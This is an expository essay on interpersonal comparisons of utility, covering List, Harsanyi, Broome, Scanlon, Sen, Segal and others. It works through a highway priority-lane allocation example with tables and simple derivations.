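List describes the disagreement as one about the gap between evidence and theory. In his terms, observations determine a theory if they logically imply it. They underdetermine it if they are consistent with both the theory and a rival that contradicts it. The choice between the two is indeterminate if, in addition, no further fact makes either one true. List treats an assignment of utility numbers to several people as a theory, and asks what would determine it if we had far better evidence than we could ever collect.

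Even if we knew everyone's rankings and choices between lotteries, we would have only cardinal non-comparability. List then supposes that we can also measure something in everyone on a common scale, such as facial expression, heartbeat, neural activity, or how readily a person picks one option when forced to choose. Assuming that the same reading indicates the same utility in everyone, we have level comparability if the reading tracks how well off people are. We have unit comparability if it tracks how much they gain when one option replaces another and we also know their choices between lotteries.

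But we can't tell from the readings whether the same reading indicates the same amount of feeling in everybody. A sceptic can multiply all of Ana's utilities by 10 and suppose that her body shows only a tenth as much of what she feels. Every reading and every choice would be the same as before. Better instruments wouldn't help, because the sceptic could make the same adjustment whatever they recorded.

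List denies that this makes comparison impossible and draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but with suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary it might also mean "undetached rabbit part". Translators still choose "rabbit", because convention and simplicity favour it. In the same way, we could accept that similar readings indicate similar utilities until we have evidence to the contrary.

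The parallel is helpful, but much more depends on the choice of a utility scale than on the choice of a dictionary. A translator will be handed a rabbit when she asks for one, whichever dictionary she uses, but an operator who adopts a different scale will let different people into the priority lane. Each user also has an interest in the convention that makes their own gains look large.

In "Judging Interpersonal Interests", first published in 1986, Davidson argued that attributing attitudes to people already involves comparing them. He therefore rejected what everyone in this debate seemed to assume, that we first find out what each person wants and then look for a way to compare. I can't observe Ana's beliefs and desires one at a time. To make sense of what she says and does, I have to suppose that she responds to much the same things as I do and mostly wants things that it makes sense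 to want. I can judge this only by my own beliefs and values, so I have already related her desires to mine when I attribute any desire to her.

This may well be true of what people want and in what order, but it's less clearly true of how strongly they want it. I could interpret everything Ana did equally well if I supposed that all her desires were ten times as strong as mine. Interpreters with different values might also compare the same two people's desires differently. Williams (2023) accepts that anyone who believes the strength of desires can be compared between people must explain which more basic facts make a desire as strong as it is, and he tries to do so.

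### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi, who also derived a version of the utilitarian sum from axioms about rational choice, had another way to connect people's scales. He used what economists now call extended preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person, with that person's tastes, in a particular situation. For example, you might prefer eating meat as Makena, who likes meat, to eating fish as Laurence, who likes fish.

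Extended preferences could supply the gamble that was missing from the example with two types of user. Suppose you have a three-in-five chance of being a type A user and a two-in-five chance of being a type B user on a rushed day, with that user's tastes in either case. You may choose a slot that you get only if you turn out to be type A, or one that you get only if you turn out to be type B. If you are indifferent between them,

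(3/5) × type A's gain = (2/5) × type B's gain

so type B's gain is 1.5 times type A's. The operator's 3 and 2 would then be on the same scale, at least according to you.

Some philosophers have doubted that such preferences make sense, since Makena can't be Laurence and knows it. Greaves and Lederman answer with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who was in a supermarket and knew that somebody was spilling sugar but didn't realise that it was him. He eventually learned something about who he was, and if beliefs can be about that, so can preferences. Makena can have such a preference while knowing who she is, just as people who are ill can prefer being well while knowing they're ill.

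The more serious difficulty is that people's extended preferences may differ. One person prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi proposed to include the causes of this difference, upbringing and genes, in the description of each life. He expected that people would agree once they were all ranking the same fully described lives.

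In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) rejects this argument. He says it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example Greaves and Lederman borrow from him, Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Olga's upbringing led her to prefer an academic's life to a banker's, and also to prefer the whole package of an academic's life, tastes and upbringing to the banker's whole package. Neil has the opposite preference between the same two packages. Including the causes of their values in the packages doesn't stop those causes from affecting which package each of them prefers.

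Someone would then have to combine everybody's extended preferences into one ranking of lives, which is another problem of social choice. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman find that a theorem similar to Arrow's applies to this problem, and they recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives at this stage.

In their other paper they argue that even a good method of combining preferences may not be enough. Take two outcomes, w and z, and suppose Ana and Ben rank the four possible lives like this:

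| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | Ben in z | Ana in w | Ana in z | Ben in w |
| Ben's ranking | Ana in z | Ben in w | Ben in z | Ana in w |

Each ranking is consistent. Ana and Ben each prefer w for their own life, so a theory that equates welfare with satisfied preferences implies that each is better off in w. They also agree that it would be better to be Ana in z than Ben in w, and better to be Ben in z than Ana in w. If the theory must also match these shared judgments, its ranking of who is better off is circular, because it places Ana in w above Ana in z, Ana in z above Ben in w, Ben in w above Ben in z, and Ben in z above Ana in w.

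To avoid the circle, we could require rational people to accept each person's ranking of that person's own life. Ana violates this requirement when she ranks Ben in z above Ben in w. Greaves and Lederman see nothing irrational in this, at least on the usual understanding of rationality. Olga, for example, might think so little of a banker's values that she wants them to go unsatisfied if she ever comes to have them.

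A defender of extended preferences can adopt a stricter standard of rationality, on which a fully informed and rational person's preferences always match the facts about who is better off. This restores respect for people's rankings of their own lives. But if Olga and Neil can both be rational and still disagree, their lives must be incomparable, and in a whole country someone would disagree with nearly every comparison between two people. If even one rational person thought education was bad, we could not say that a more educated life was better.

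If rationality instead requires everyone to agree, the explanation becomes circular. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman conclude that someone who equates welfare with satisfied preferences should compare people's welfare in some other way. They suggest either comparing how high outcomes rank in each person's own preferences or treating the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people.

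### Hausman's case against preference satisfaction

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman used the problem of comparison as an argument against the whole idea that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out his reasoning in three steps:

1. We can compare how far two people's preferences are satisfied only with the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's best option a utility of 1 and everyone's worst option a utility of 0.
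2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. If a conception of well-being doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, we should reject it.

The first step has some appeal because somebody who has their favourite option can't be any more satisfied, as far as their preferences go. But the results might be unfair. Suppose Ana's highest ambition is a small house and Ben's is a palace. If they both live in small houses, Ana is at 1 and Ben may be at 0.3. An operator who wanted to help the worse-off person would have to help Ben, although the only difference between them is that he wants more.

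Weintraub thinks that Hausman's arguments for the first step fail, and that the third step, if correct, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. The third step is also doubtful because, even if Ben is less satisfied, as the zero-one rule implies, we might still deny that this entitles him to anything. List reads Hausman as making roughly this point himself, by arguing that the rule is warranted for preference satisfaction but that preference satisfaction isn't the morally relevant notion that utilitarian welfare economics needs.

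Broome agrees with Robbins that we can't compare people's well-being if all our information about it comes from their preferences. But he thinks we can compare it, so he concludes that some of our information must come from elsewhere. It therefore helps to settle what we want to compare before we ask whether evidence could decide the comparison, as *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* suggests. Robbins's second premise is much more plausible for the strength of preferences than for health or pain.

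### Comparison as an open value judgement

A planner could also accept Robbins's conclusion and still make comparisons. An operator may give both types of user an average urgency of 2 because she has decided that neither type should count for more than the other, whether or not she believes that they feel equally strongly about the priority lane.

List shows how such decisions can produce the comparability classes. Suppose a planner picks a fixed level of deprivation and a fixed level of plenty, and stipulates that everyone gains equally in moving from the first to the second. If we also know people's choices between lotteries, this is enough for unit comparability. If she stipulates instead that everyone at the first level is equally well off, and likewise everyone at the second, we get full comparability. She can let the bundle of goods that counts as deprivation differ between people,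 so that somebody with an expensive illness needs more to escape it.

A drawback of this approach is that "Let type B users in, because they gain more" sounds like a reason based on facts about the users, but it depends partly on the planner's own decision about how to weight their gains. A type A user is entitled to ask why she weighted them that way. The planner can answer with a moral argument about equal treatment, and she can give Robbins's visitor the same answer. The lack of experimental support doesn't make that answer arbitrary. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that society can rank claims by an agreed standard of urgency is a related approach.

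The planner would still have to make value judgements if comparisons between persons were factual. Robbins added that even if economists could show that a policy increased total satisfaction, they would still have to show that governments ought to increase it.

### Comparability by degrees

In 1970 Amartya Sen asked whether the emperor Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. He used the example to show that we can answer some questions about gains and losses without an exact scale. We may not know how many units of a citizen's loss equal one unit of Nero's pleasure, but no sensible figure would make the fire good on balance. Sen called this partial comparability.

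As Pivato describes it, Sen's model uses the utilitarian sum but leaves open how much weight each person's gains receive. It allows a set of reasonable lists of weights instead of a single list. One outcome ranks above another if its weighted sum is larger under every list in the set. If different lists rank two outcomes differently, those outcomes remain unranked.

Suppose that each user of either type gets into the priority lane on 25 per cent of days, and type B users get in only on rushed days. The long-run gains are then 0.5 for type A and 0.75 for type B. If the operator instead lets type A users in on 30 per cent of days and type B users on 20 per cent, both types gain 0.6. The Pareto principle doesn't help us choose, because type B does better under the first allocation and type A under the second.

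Let one unit of gain for a type A user be worth s units for a type B user. Measured in type B's units, the totals for one user of each type are

First allocation: 0.5s + 0.75

Second allocation: 0.6s + 0.6

The first total is larger exactly when 0.15 is greater than 0.1s, that is, when s is below 1.5. For comparison, the table includes a third allocation, in which type A users get in on 35 per cent of days and type B users on 15 per cent, half of them rushed and half quiet.

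| Value of s | First: 0.5 and 0.75 | Second: 0.6 and 0.6 | Third: 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

The first allocation has the largest total for every value of s between 0.5 and 1.2, so an operator who is confident that s lies in that range doesn't need to know anything more about it. If she is confident only that s lies between 0.5 and 2, she can't rank the first two allocations, but she can still reject the third, which has a smaller total than either of them throughout that range. She couldn't have rejected it using the Pareto principle alone, because type A users do best under the third allocation.

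If s could be any positive number, we would have cardinal non-comparability, and the operator could rank only the pairs that the Pareto principle already ranks. If she knew s exactly, we would have unit comparability, and she could rank outcomes by the ordinary utilitarian sum. Between these two extremes, she can rank more pairs as the range of s narrows. Sen's dictatorship result doesn't apply here, because it concerns rules that must rank every pair of outcomes.

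Pivato's model of approximate comparison describes people by their physical state, which includes health and wealth, and their psychological state, which includes beliefs and desires. It ranks some combinations of the two above others without needing utility numbers, and leaves many pairs unranked. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any view of welfare. If they all live in similar conditions, it may be impossible to say who is better off. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to fund disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

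He also suggests that rough comparisons might come from chains of judgements. Perhaps each of us can judge accurately only between people whose psychology resembles our own. Ana can compare herself with people somewhat like her, and they can compare themselves with people somewhat like them. As long as these judgements are consistent, they can connect people who have little in common.

Whether the operator's range ends at 1.2 or 1.25 doesn't matter in this example, because the first allocation has the larger total as long as the whole range lies below 1.5. The operator does need to justify excluding 1.5, and Robbins would regard that as a value judgement too. If she sets the range by asking users for their extended preferences and including every value of s that any of them implies, one user with an unusual view can raise the upper end from 1.2 to 2 and leave the choice undecided.

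## Three meanings of urgency

Suppose one place remains in the priority lane and three drivers want it. Ana is taking her son to dialysis, as she does three times a week, and is calm about it. Ben is going to a football match and is desperate not to miss the start, as he is every week. Cara is going to a job interview. She wants the place less strongly than Ben does, but she hasn't had such an important trip for months. Each can call their own trip the most urgent because each means something different by the word.

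| Meaning of urgency | Whose trip stands out | What the operator has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Moral importance of the interest at stake | Ana's | Different people's interests, by a standard they can share |
| Strength of preference now | Ben's | Different people's preferences, in a common unit |
| Importance of today within one life | Cara's | Each person's today with that person's other days |

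### The monument and the decent diet

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) divides standards for comparing what happens to different people into subjective ones, which rest solely on the preferences of those affected, and objective ones, which do not. He argues that judging the moral urgency of people's claims by a subjective standard gives results that conflict sharply with our intuitions.

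In Scanlon's best-known example, a man would forgo a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this makes the man's claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from others. In a passage that Cohen (1989) quotes in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Scanlon writes that when a stranger wants our help with some interest, how strong the claim is "depends upon what that interest is". Caring about it more doesn't necessarily give the stranger a stronger claim. He allows that the man may have some claim to help with the monument.

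The example avoids the difficulty of measuring preferences, because both interests belong to the same man and his willingness to go hungry shows which he ranks higher. If the strength of a preference determined the strength of a claim, his claim to help with the monument would be at least as strong as his claim to food. Anyone who thinks the food is more urgent must be relying on something else. A defender of the subjective standard could answer that we secretly doubt the man's preference and expect him to regret it once he is hungry. That may explain some people's reaction, but others will still think the food is more urgent even if the man has gone hungry for years without regret.

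### Triage as a shared standard

Emergency departments use an objective standard of urgency. A triage nurse checks signs such as a patient's breathing, pulse and consciousness, then assigns the patient to one of a few categories, often five, based on the risk of death or serious harm if treatment is delayed. Someone with a severe allergic reaction goes ahead of someone with advanced cancer who has come in with a sprained wrist, although the second patient may be much worse off overall. The nurse asks patients how much pain they are in but treats the answer as evidence about their condition, and how strongly they want to be seen doesn't affect their place in the queue.

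People with very different aims accept this standard, probably because almost any aim requires staying alive and uninjured. But it has two limits for other kinds of allocation. Its categories rank patients without measuring how much their urgency differs, so a nurse can say that one patient should go first but not that his case is twice as urgent. The categories also cover only health, so the highway operator can use them for Ana's trip to dialysis but not to choose between Ben's match and Cara's interview.

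### Does a shared standard override what people care about?

Ben may object that the operator is replacing his priorities with her own. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve makes the related demand that, as far as is reasonable, each person should be able to recognise in any public standard of welfare the things she wants for herself, weighted by their importance to her. The monument builder would not recognise his own priorities in a standard that put food first.

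Scanlon replies, in an argument he develops in *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), that a standard for settling claims is not meant to measure how good a life is for the person who lives it. Two people might have equal shares of Rawls's primary goods even though one has a much happier and more successful life. Rawls leaves out this difference because he measures only what social institutions are responsible for providing. Similarly, we can accept that the monument matters more than food in the man's own life, and leave him free to go hungry for it, but deny that other people owe him as much help with building it as with getting food.

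Scanlon also gives a reason to expect the two measures to differ. How well a person's life goes depends largely on success in their main aims, as long as those are worth pursuing, and people differ in the aims they adopt. Someone choosing a rule for people in general doesn't yet know what those aims will be. Under the rule, people could get help with whatever aims they turn out to have, or they could get particular kinds of help that everyone has reason to want. Choosing between these means deciding how far people are responsible for providing what their own aims require. Scanlon regards this as a moral choice, which can't be settled by a neutral measure of well-being.

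This answers the charge of overriding, but it leaves open which objective standard is right. In 1975 Scanlon wrote that the reasons for using one seemed "inconclusive and possibly circular". They may be circular because we rely on ideas about what people owe each other to construct the standard, then use it to work out what they owe each other. By 1996 he thought that a justification could contain moral premises as long as it didn't presuppose the principle it was meant to support. People who reject the premises will still reject the standard, which is a smaller problem for dialysis than for football.

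Cohen is also less willing than Scanlon to give the monument lower priority. If everyone should be equally able to worship, and this man's worship happens to be expensive, Cohen sees nothing very odd in his asking for a public subsidy. But he thinks the claim would lapse if the religion required a monument because of its expense, since the expense would then be part of the man's commitment and he wouldn't choose to be rid of it.

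### How strongly someone wants it now

An operator who wants to respect Ben's own priorities could try to measure how much he wants the place. But as with the two types of user, Ben's choices would show only how much he wants it today compared with other days. To compare Ben with Cara, the operator needs a common unit.

Once she has a unit, she has to decide what to do with the result. Maximizing the utilitarian sum gives the place to whoever would gain most, however small the difference. Broome thinks this can be unfair to the others. In his account, a person has a claim to a good when they should have it because it is owed to them, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, he suggests giving each person a chance of getting it proportional to their claim. He doesn't require exact proportion, only that equal claims get equal satisfaction,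 stronger claims get more, and weaker claims still get some.

Fairness in this sense concerns only how people are treated relative to each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness can be perfectly achieved even if all the candidates get nothing, provided that their claims are equal. So we need a separate reason to hand out the good at all, and that reason can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because doing so achieves so much more good.

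Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, takes the proportion literally and asks which social welfare function it implies. Suppose one person would gain u from a good and another would gain v, and neither gains anything without it. If the first gets it with probability p, the chances are proportional to the gains when

p / (1 − p) = u / v, so p = u / (u + v)

With gains of 30 and 15, the chances are 2/3 and 1/3. Segal shows that an operator who maximised the sum of the square roots of people's expected gains would choose the same lottery. That sum is

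√(pu) + √((1 − p)v)

The sum is highest where a small increase in p adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second. This requires √(u/p) = √(v/(1 − p)), which rearranges to the proportion above.

The Nash product of the same expected gains is p(1 − p)uv, which is highest at p = 1/2 whatever u and v are. Segal also found a reading of proportional claims that fits the Nash product. Suppose a boat can carry either two light people or one heavy person, so that each light person needs half as much of its capacity as the heavy person does. If this makes a light person's claim twice as strong, the pair should be saved with probability 2/3. The Nash product is highest at this probability, while the sum of square roots is highest at 4/5.

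Segal tries the two functions on other cases to decide between them. In one, two patients are in danger of dying and only one dose of a medicine is available. The dose would work with probability 1/2 for the first patient and 1/4 for the second, and survival is worth the same to both.

| Function maximised | Chances of getting the dose | Chances of being saved by it | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
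| Utilitarian sum | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Sum of square roots | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/12 | 0.42 |
| Nash product | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.38 |

The patients may be equally urgent by triage standards, since both could die without the dose. They differ in how likely they are to benefit, which rescuers also consider when a disaster leaves them with too few resources to treat everyone.

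Segal favours the sum of square roots, partly because of a case in which a thousand people are stranded on one island, one person is stranded on each of 1,000 others, and a boat that holds a thousand can visit only one island. The Nash product gives the crowded island only a 1/2 chance of being visited, and otherwise the boat rescues a single person. The sum of square roots gives the crowded island a chance of 1,000/1,001. This is a strong objection to using the Nash product for a single rescue. But the sum of square roots requires everyone's gains to be measured in a common unit. If we record the first person's gain of 30 as 3, that person's chance falls from 2/3 to 1/6, whereas the Nash product still gives 1/2. And if the gains measure only how much people want something, which Scanlon would say is the wrong thing to measure, a devout enough monument builder would get a better chance of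 the money than someone who needed it for food.

Segal himself hesitates when the allocation is repeated. Suppose two patients need a medicine every day to stay alive. The first needs one unit a day, the second needs two, and the total supply is 180 units. If all of it must be allocated at once, maximizing the sum of square roots keeps them alive for 120 and 30 days, and maximizing the Nash product keeps them alive for 90 and 45. If the units arrive daily, Segal thinks it most natural to treat both patients for 60 days, because the operator faces the same decision each day and should make the same choice.

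### A late-running commuter and a punctual one

Missing a dose is fatal, but a driver who misses the priority lane today can use it tomorrow, so it is useful to know how urgent today is compared with that driver's other days. Elokda and colleagues examine this kind of urgency by contrasting two pairs of users.

The users in the first pair have rushed days equally often, but one user's numbers are all larger by the same factor, for example 10 and 30 instead of 1 and 3. Both count a rushed day as worth three quiet ones, so they would make the same choices about when to use the lane. Elokda and colleagues argue that the factor should make no difference if there is no reason to give either user lasting priority. Sometimes there is such a reason. For example, the operator might let the user with the larger numbers in more often if a bad back makes every minute in traffic painful for her. The operator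 would then be relying on a view about pain, since both users have the same pattern of rushed and quiet days.

In the second pair, the users have the same average urgency but one is in a hurry more often. Call them Dan and Eva, and suppose that their rushed days are independent of each other:

| | Rushed days | Urgency when rushed | Urgency otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | one half | 3 | 1 | 2 |
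| Eva | one quarter | 5 | 1 | 2 |

When both are rushed, Elokda and colleagues would let Eva in first, because she asks for priority less often and her rushed days stand out more from her other days. They describe this as fair and efficient.

Whether they are right depends on what the operator is deciding. Suppose she has already settled that Dan and Eva will each get in on a quarter of days, never both on the same day. They are both rushed on one eighth of days. If Eva always wins then, she can use all her places on rushed days, for a long-run gain of 5 × 1/4 = 1.25. Dan is rushed on another three eighths of days when Eva isn't, so he can do the same and gain 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. If Dan wins instead, he still gains 0.75, but Eva has to take half her places on quiet days and her gain falls to 0.75. Letting Eva in first therefore helps her without hurting Dan. This argument doesn't compare Dan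 with Eva, and would still work if we multiplied all of Eva's numbers by ten. It works because Dan has other rushed days to move to, which someone who is rushed every day would not have.

Suppose that Dan asks for more than a quarter of days. Taking an extra eighth from Eva's rushed days and using it on his own rushed days would give him 3/8 and cost her 5/8. These amounts can be compared only if the two averages really are equal, which the operator assumed. She could just as reasonably have assumed that a rushed day is equally urgent for everybody. Eva's numbers would then be 3 and 0.6, and Dan's gain would equal her loss. Comparing each person's own days helps the operator decide when Dan and Eva should get in, but not how often.

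To decide how often, she might want to know why Dan is so often in a hurry. He may have to wait for a nursery to open, or he may stay up late playing games. Cohen reports Scanlon's answer to a similar question about strong preferences. The same intense interest might come from a deliberate decision or grow almost unnoticed out of chance encounters, and Scanlon thought this made no difference to a person's claim to help in satisfying it. Cohen disagrees. If two people have the same expensive interest and neither can now get rid of it, he has more sympathy for the one who developed it without noticing than for the one who chose it knowing what it would cost. The operator should ask whether Dan could have avoided being late if Cohen's view carries over to commuting, or what happens to Dan or the child when Dan is late if Scanlon's does.

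## Comparing gains: the utilitarian sum and the search for a common unit

To weigh Dan's extra places against the ones Eva would lose, the operator needs a unit that measures both. If she has one but can't compare how well off Dan and Eva are, a few conditions from the earlier theorems commit her to adding up gains, though finding the unit is much harder than proving this result.

### The subtraction argument

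Suppose two outcomes give Ana and Ben the utilities (1, 5) and (4, 2). Both pairs add up to 6, and the operator has to rank them equally.

1. Unrestricted domain, independence and Pareto indifference make utilities the only input, so she can rank the two pairs of numbers without knowing anything else about the outcomes.
2. Unit comparability lets us subtract one amount from all of Ana's utilities and another from all of Ben's without changing the ranking. Subtracting 1 from Ana's and 2 from Ben's leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0).
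3. By anonymity, (0, 3) and (3, 0) are equally good, because they differ only in who gets the 3. So (1, 5) and (4, 2) are equally good too.

The weak Pareto principle then implies that when totals differ, the larger total ranks higher. For example, (1, 5) has a total of 6 and (4, 1) has a total of 5. Taking half a unit from each person at (1, 5) gives (0.5, 4.5), which also has a total of 5 and therefore ties with (4, 1). Both people are better off at (1, 5) than at (0.5, 4.5), so (1, 5) ranks above (4, 1).

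Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, extend the argument to any number of people by repeating the subtraction. At each stage they arrange both lists from highest to lowest, which anonymity allows, and then subtract the smaller of the two numbers in each position. With three people and a total of 9 it goes like this:

| Step | First outcome | Second outcome |
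|---|---|---|
| Start | 7, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 1 |
| Subtract 4, 2 and 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Rearrange | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Subtract 2, 0 and 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Rearrange | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The two lists are now identical, so the original outcomes tie. The proof doesn't need continuity, and it never multiplies anyone's utilities.

An egalitarian will object to the subtraction. Ana and Ben are 4 apart at (1, 5) and 2 apart at (4, 2), which might be a reason to prefer the second outcome. After the subtraction they are 3 apart in both. If the original gaps meant something, we were wrong to change them. The proof shows that an operator who can compare only gains cannot act on a concern for equality, but it gives an egalitarian no reason to abandon that concern.

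Blackorby and colleagues also derive the sum without restricting what the operator can compare. They assume that an extra unit of utility is equally good for society whoever receives it, and add the weak Pareto principle. This is hardly an independent argument, since few non-utilitarians would accept the first assumption. A theorem they credit to Eric Maskin (1978) needs weaker assumptions. It allows full comparability and assumes continuity, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, and that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. With three or more people, only the sum satisfies all these conditions.

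Without anonymity, the operator may give people different weights. The proof in d'Aspremont's *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (1985) depends on a single tie. Suppose the operator thinks a gain of 3 for Ana exactly makes up for a loss of 2 for Ben. Under unit comparability, she must then accept the same ratio however well off the two are, so a gain of 30 for Ana makes up for a loss of 20 for Ben. She is therefore maximising 2 times Ana's utility plus 3 times Ben's.

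### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The subtraction argument starts from a common unit. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, arrived at a sum without assuming one. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries over social outcomes and makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so we can measure that person's cardinal utility as we did for the traveller choosing between cities.
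2. Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that society's utility has the form

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

for some numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b. If we also assume the strong Pareto principle for lotteries, we can choose weights that are all positive.

Two lotteries show where the addition comes from. One gives an even chance of the utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other an even chance of (0, 0) and (1, 1). Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from either lottery, so both are indifferent and society must be too. Since society also values a lottery at the average of its prizes,

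½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(0, 0) + ½W(1, 1)

If we set W(0, 0) to zero, then W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), so benefiting both people is worth as much as benefiting Ana alone plus benefiting Ben alone. Someone who values equal outcomes could reject this, because only the second lottery is certain to leave Ana and Ben equal.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An observer could count either Ana's or Ben's gains double and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. The weights alone also don't show how much each person matters. If the operator writes 20 instead of 2 for type A users and divides their weight by ten, she makes the same decisions. We could require equal weights by adding anonymity, but what equal weights mean depends on the units we choose.

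### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that even a weighted sum of Harsanyi's utilities needn't be a weighted sum of well-being. According to Weymark's summary of the objection in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), expected utility theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusions require cardinal utility. The theory's axioms are about how people rank lotteries. We usually represent such a ranking by averaging numbers assigned to each lottery's outcomes, but the squares of those averages would represent it just as well. Sen complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare could be the sum.

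Suppose, for example, that a person's well-being is the square of the utility we infer from their choices between lotteries.

| Outcome | Utilities from lotteries | Sum | Well-being | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 and 0 | 10 | 100 and 0 | 100 |
| y | 6 and 8 | 14 | 36 and 64 | 100 |

A utilitarian who adds up well-being thinks x and y are equally good. An observer who adds up the lottery utilities prefers y, and someone who gives priority to the worse off might too. So Harsanyi's formula could describe a rule that utilitarians reject.

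In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) supply the independent concept that Sen asked for. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who has her own measure of everyone's well-being and uses its sum to rank outcomes that involve no risk. Her measure must agree with each person's ranking of those outcomes, but it need not depend on lotteries. They then assume that she can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions.

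In our example, the observer contradicts herself. She thinks that well-being of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (36, 64) is equally good. By Harsanyi's theorem, her ranking must also follow some weighted sum of lottery utilities, which are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 8). The first two tie only if the weights are equal, but then the third has a sum of 14 and the others have a sum of 10. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's interests are varied enough and the measures are continuous, she avoids such a contradiction only if her measure of each person's well-being is itself a lottery utility, up to the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being as the first observer measures it.

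A utilitarian can avoid this conclusion by refusing to extend her ranking in this way. In the example, everybody would prefer 36 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing, because the 36 units give a utility of 6 and the gamble gives an average utility of 5. She might still choose the gamble for them, since it offers 50 units on average. But she would be overriding a preference that everyone shares, and Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would defend doing that.

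Another reply is that there was never a definite quantity for Harsanyi to miss. Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that before decision theory, utilitarians used words like "well-being" without settling how to measure differences in it. They could say that one outcome was better for Ana than another, but several scales fitted what they said about how much better. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to pick one of those scales and ask whether utilitarianism was true on it. Harsanyi called Sen's alternative an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", because Sen would have society maximise a sum of lottery utilities while refusing to call them welfare.

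Sen thought he knew from introspection how large the gaps in people's welfare were. If he was right, the choice of scale is more than a matter of words. Greaves thinks claiming such knowledge by intuition isn't enough, but also rejects the view that a concept has no content without a procedure for measuring it.

I find no reply here that determines the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that unequal weights are a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view, and Greaves accepts this part of the criticism and sets it aside. The operator still has to decide how much of Ben's gain equals one unit of Ana's.

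### Giving everyone the same range or the same spread

One way to choose the unit is to put each person's utilities on the zero-one scale that Hausman criticised, which runs from their worst outcome to their best. Adding up these utilities is called relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave it an axiomatic foundation in 1999. The rule treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. If the only question is who gets the lane today, the gain to a driver who barely cares counts as much as the gain to one trying to reach a hospital.

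The results also depend on which outcomes we include. If we consider only whether a user gets in today, getting in is worth 1 to a type A user and 1 to a type B user in a hurry, so they tie, although the operator wrote down 2 and 3. If we instead consider whole policies, from never getting in to getting in every day, the best long-run gain is 2 for both types. After we divide by 2, getting in on a rushed day is still worth 1.5 times as much to a type B user as getting in on an ordinary day is to a type A user.

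This dependence violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the three-decision case from Hall and colleagues, changing only the costs of z, from 3 and 3 to 1 and 8, broke the tie between x and y. Dhillon and Mertens avoid such shifts by assuming that the list already contains everyone's best and worst possible outcomes. The worst outcome might then be a painful death, and anyone who dreads it more than other people do would have a larger range. That person's other gains would then count for less, including a place in the priority lane.

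Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, suggest a narrower range, from a person's worst to best Pareto-efficient outcome. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. They do this partly in response to Kenneth Arrow, who called the ordinary zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for letting the addition of inferior options affect the ranking.

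To test the repair on the same case, suppose z costs the two people 5 and 8, which is worse for both than x or y. The full ranges become 3 and 6, and x again wins by 4/3 to 5/3. But z isn't efficient, so Gonczarowski and Segev would ignore it and keep the tie. If z instead costs 1 and 8, it is the best decision for the first person and therefore efficient. The ranges they use are then also 3 and 6, and x wins. Gonczarowski and Segev accept this because their version of independence applies only when each person's best outcome and worst efficient outcome stay the same.

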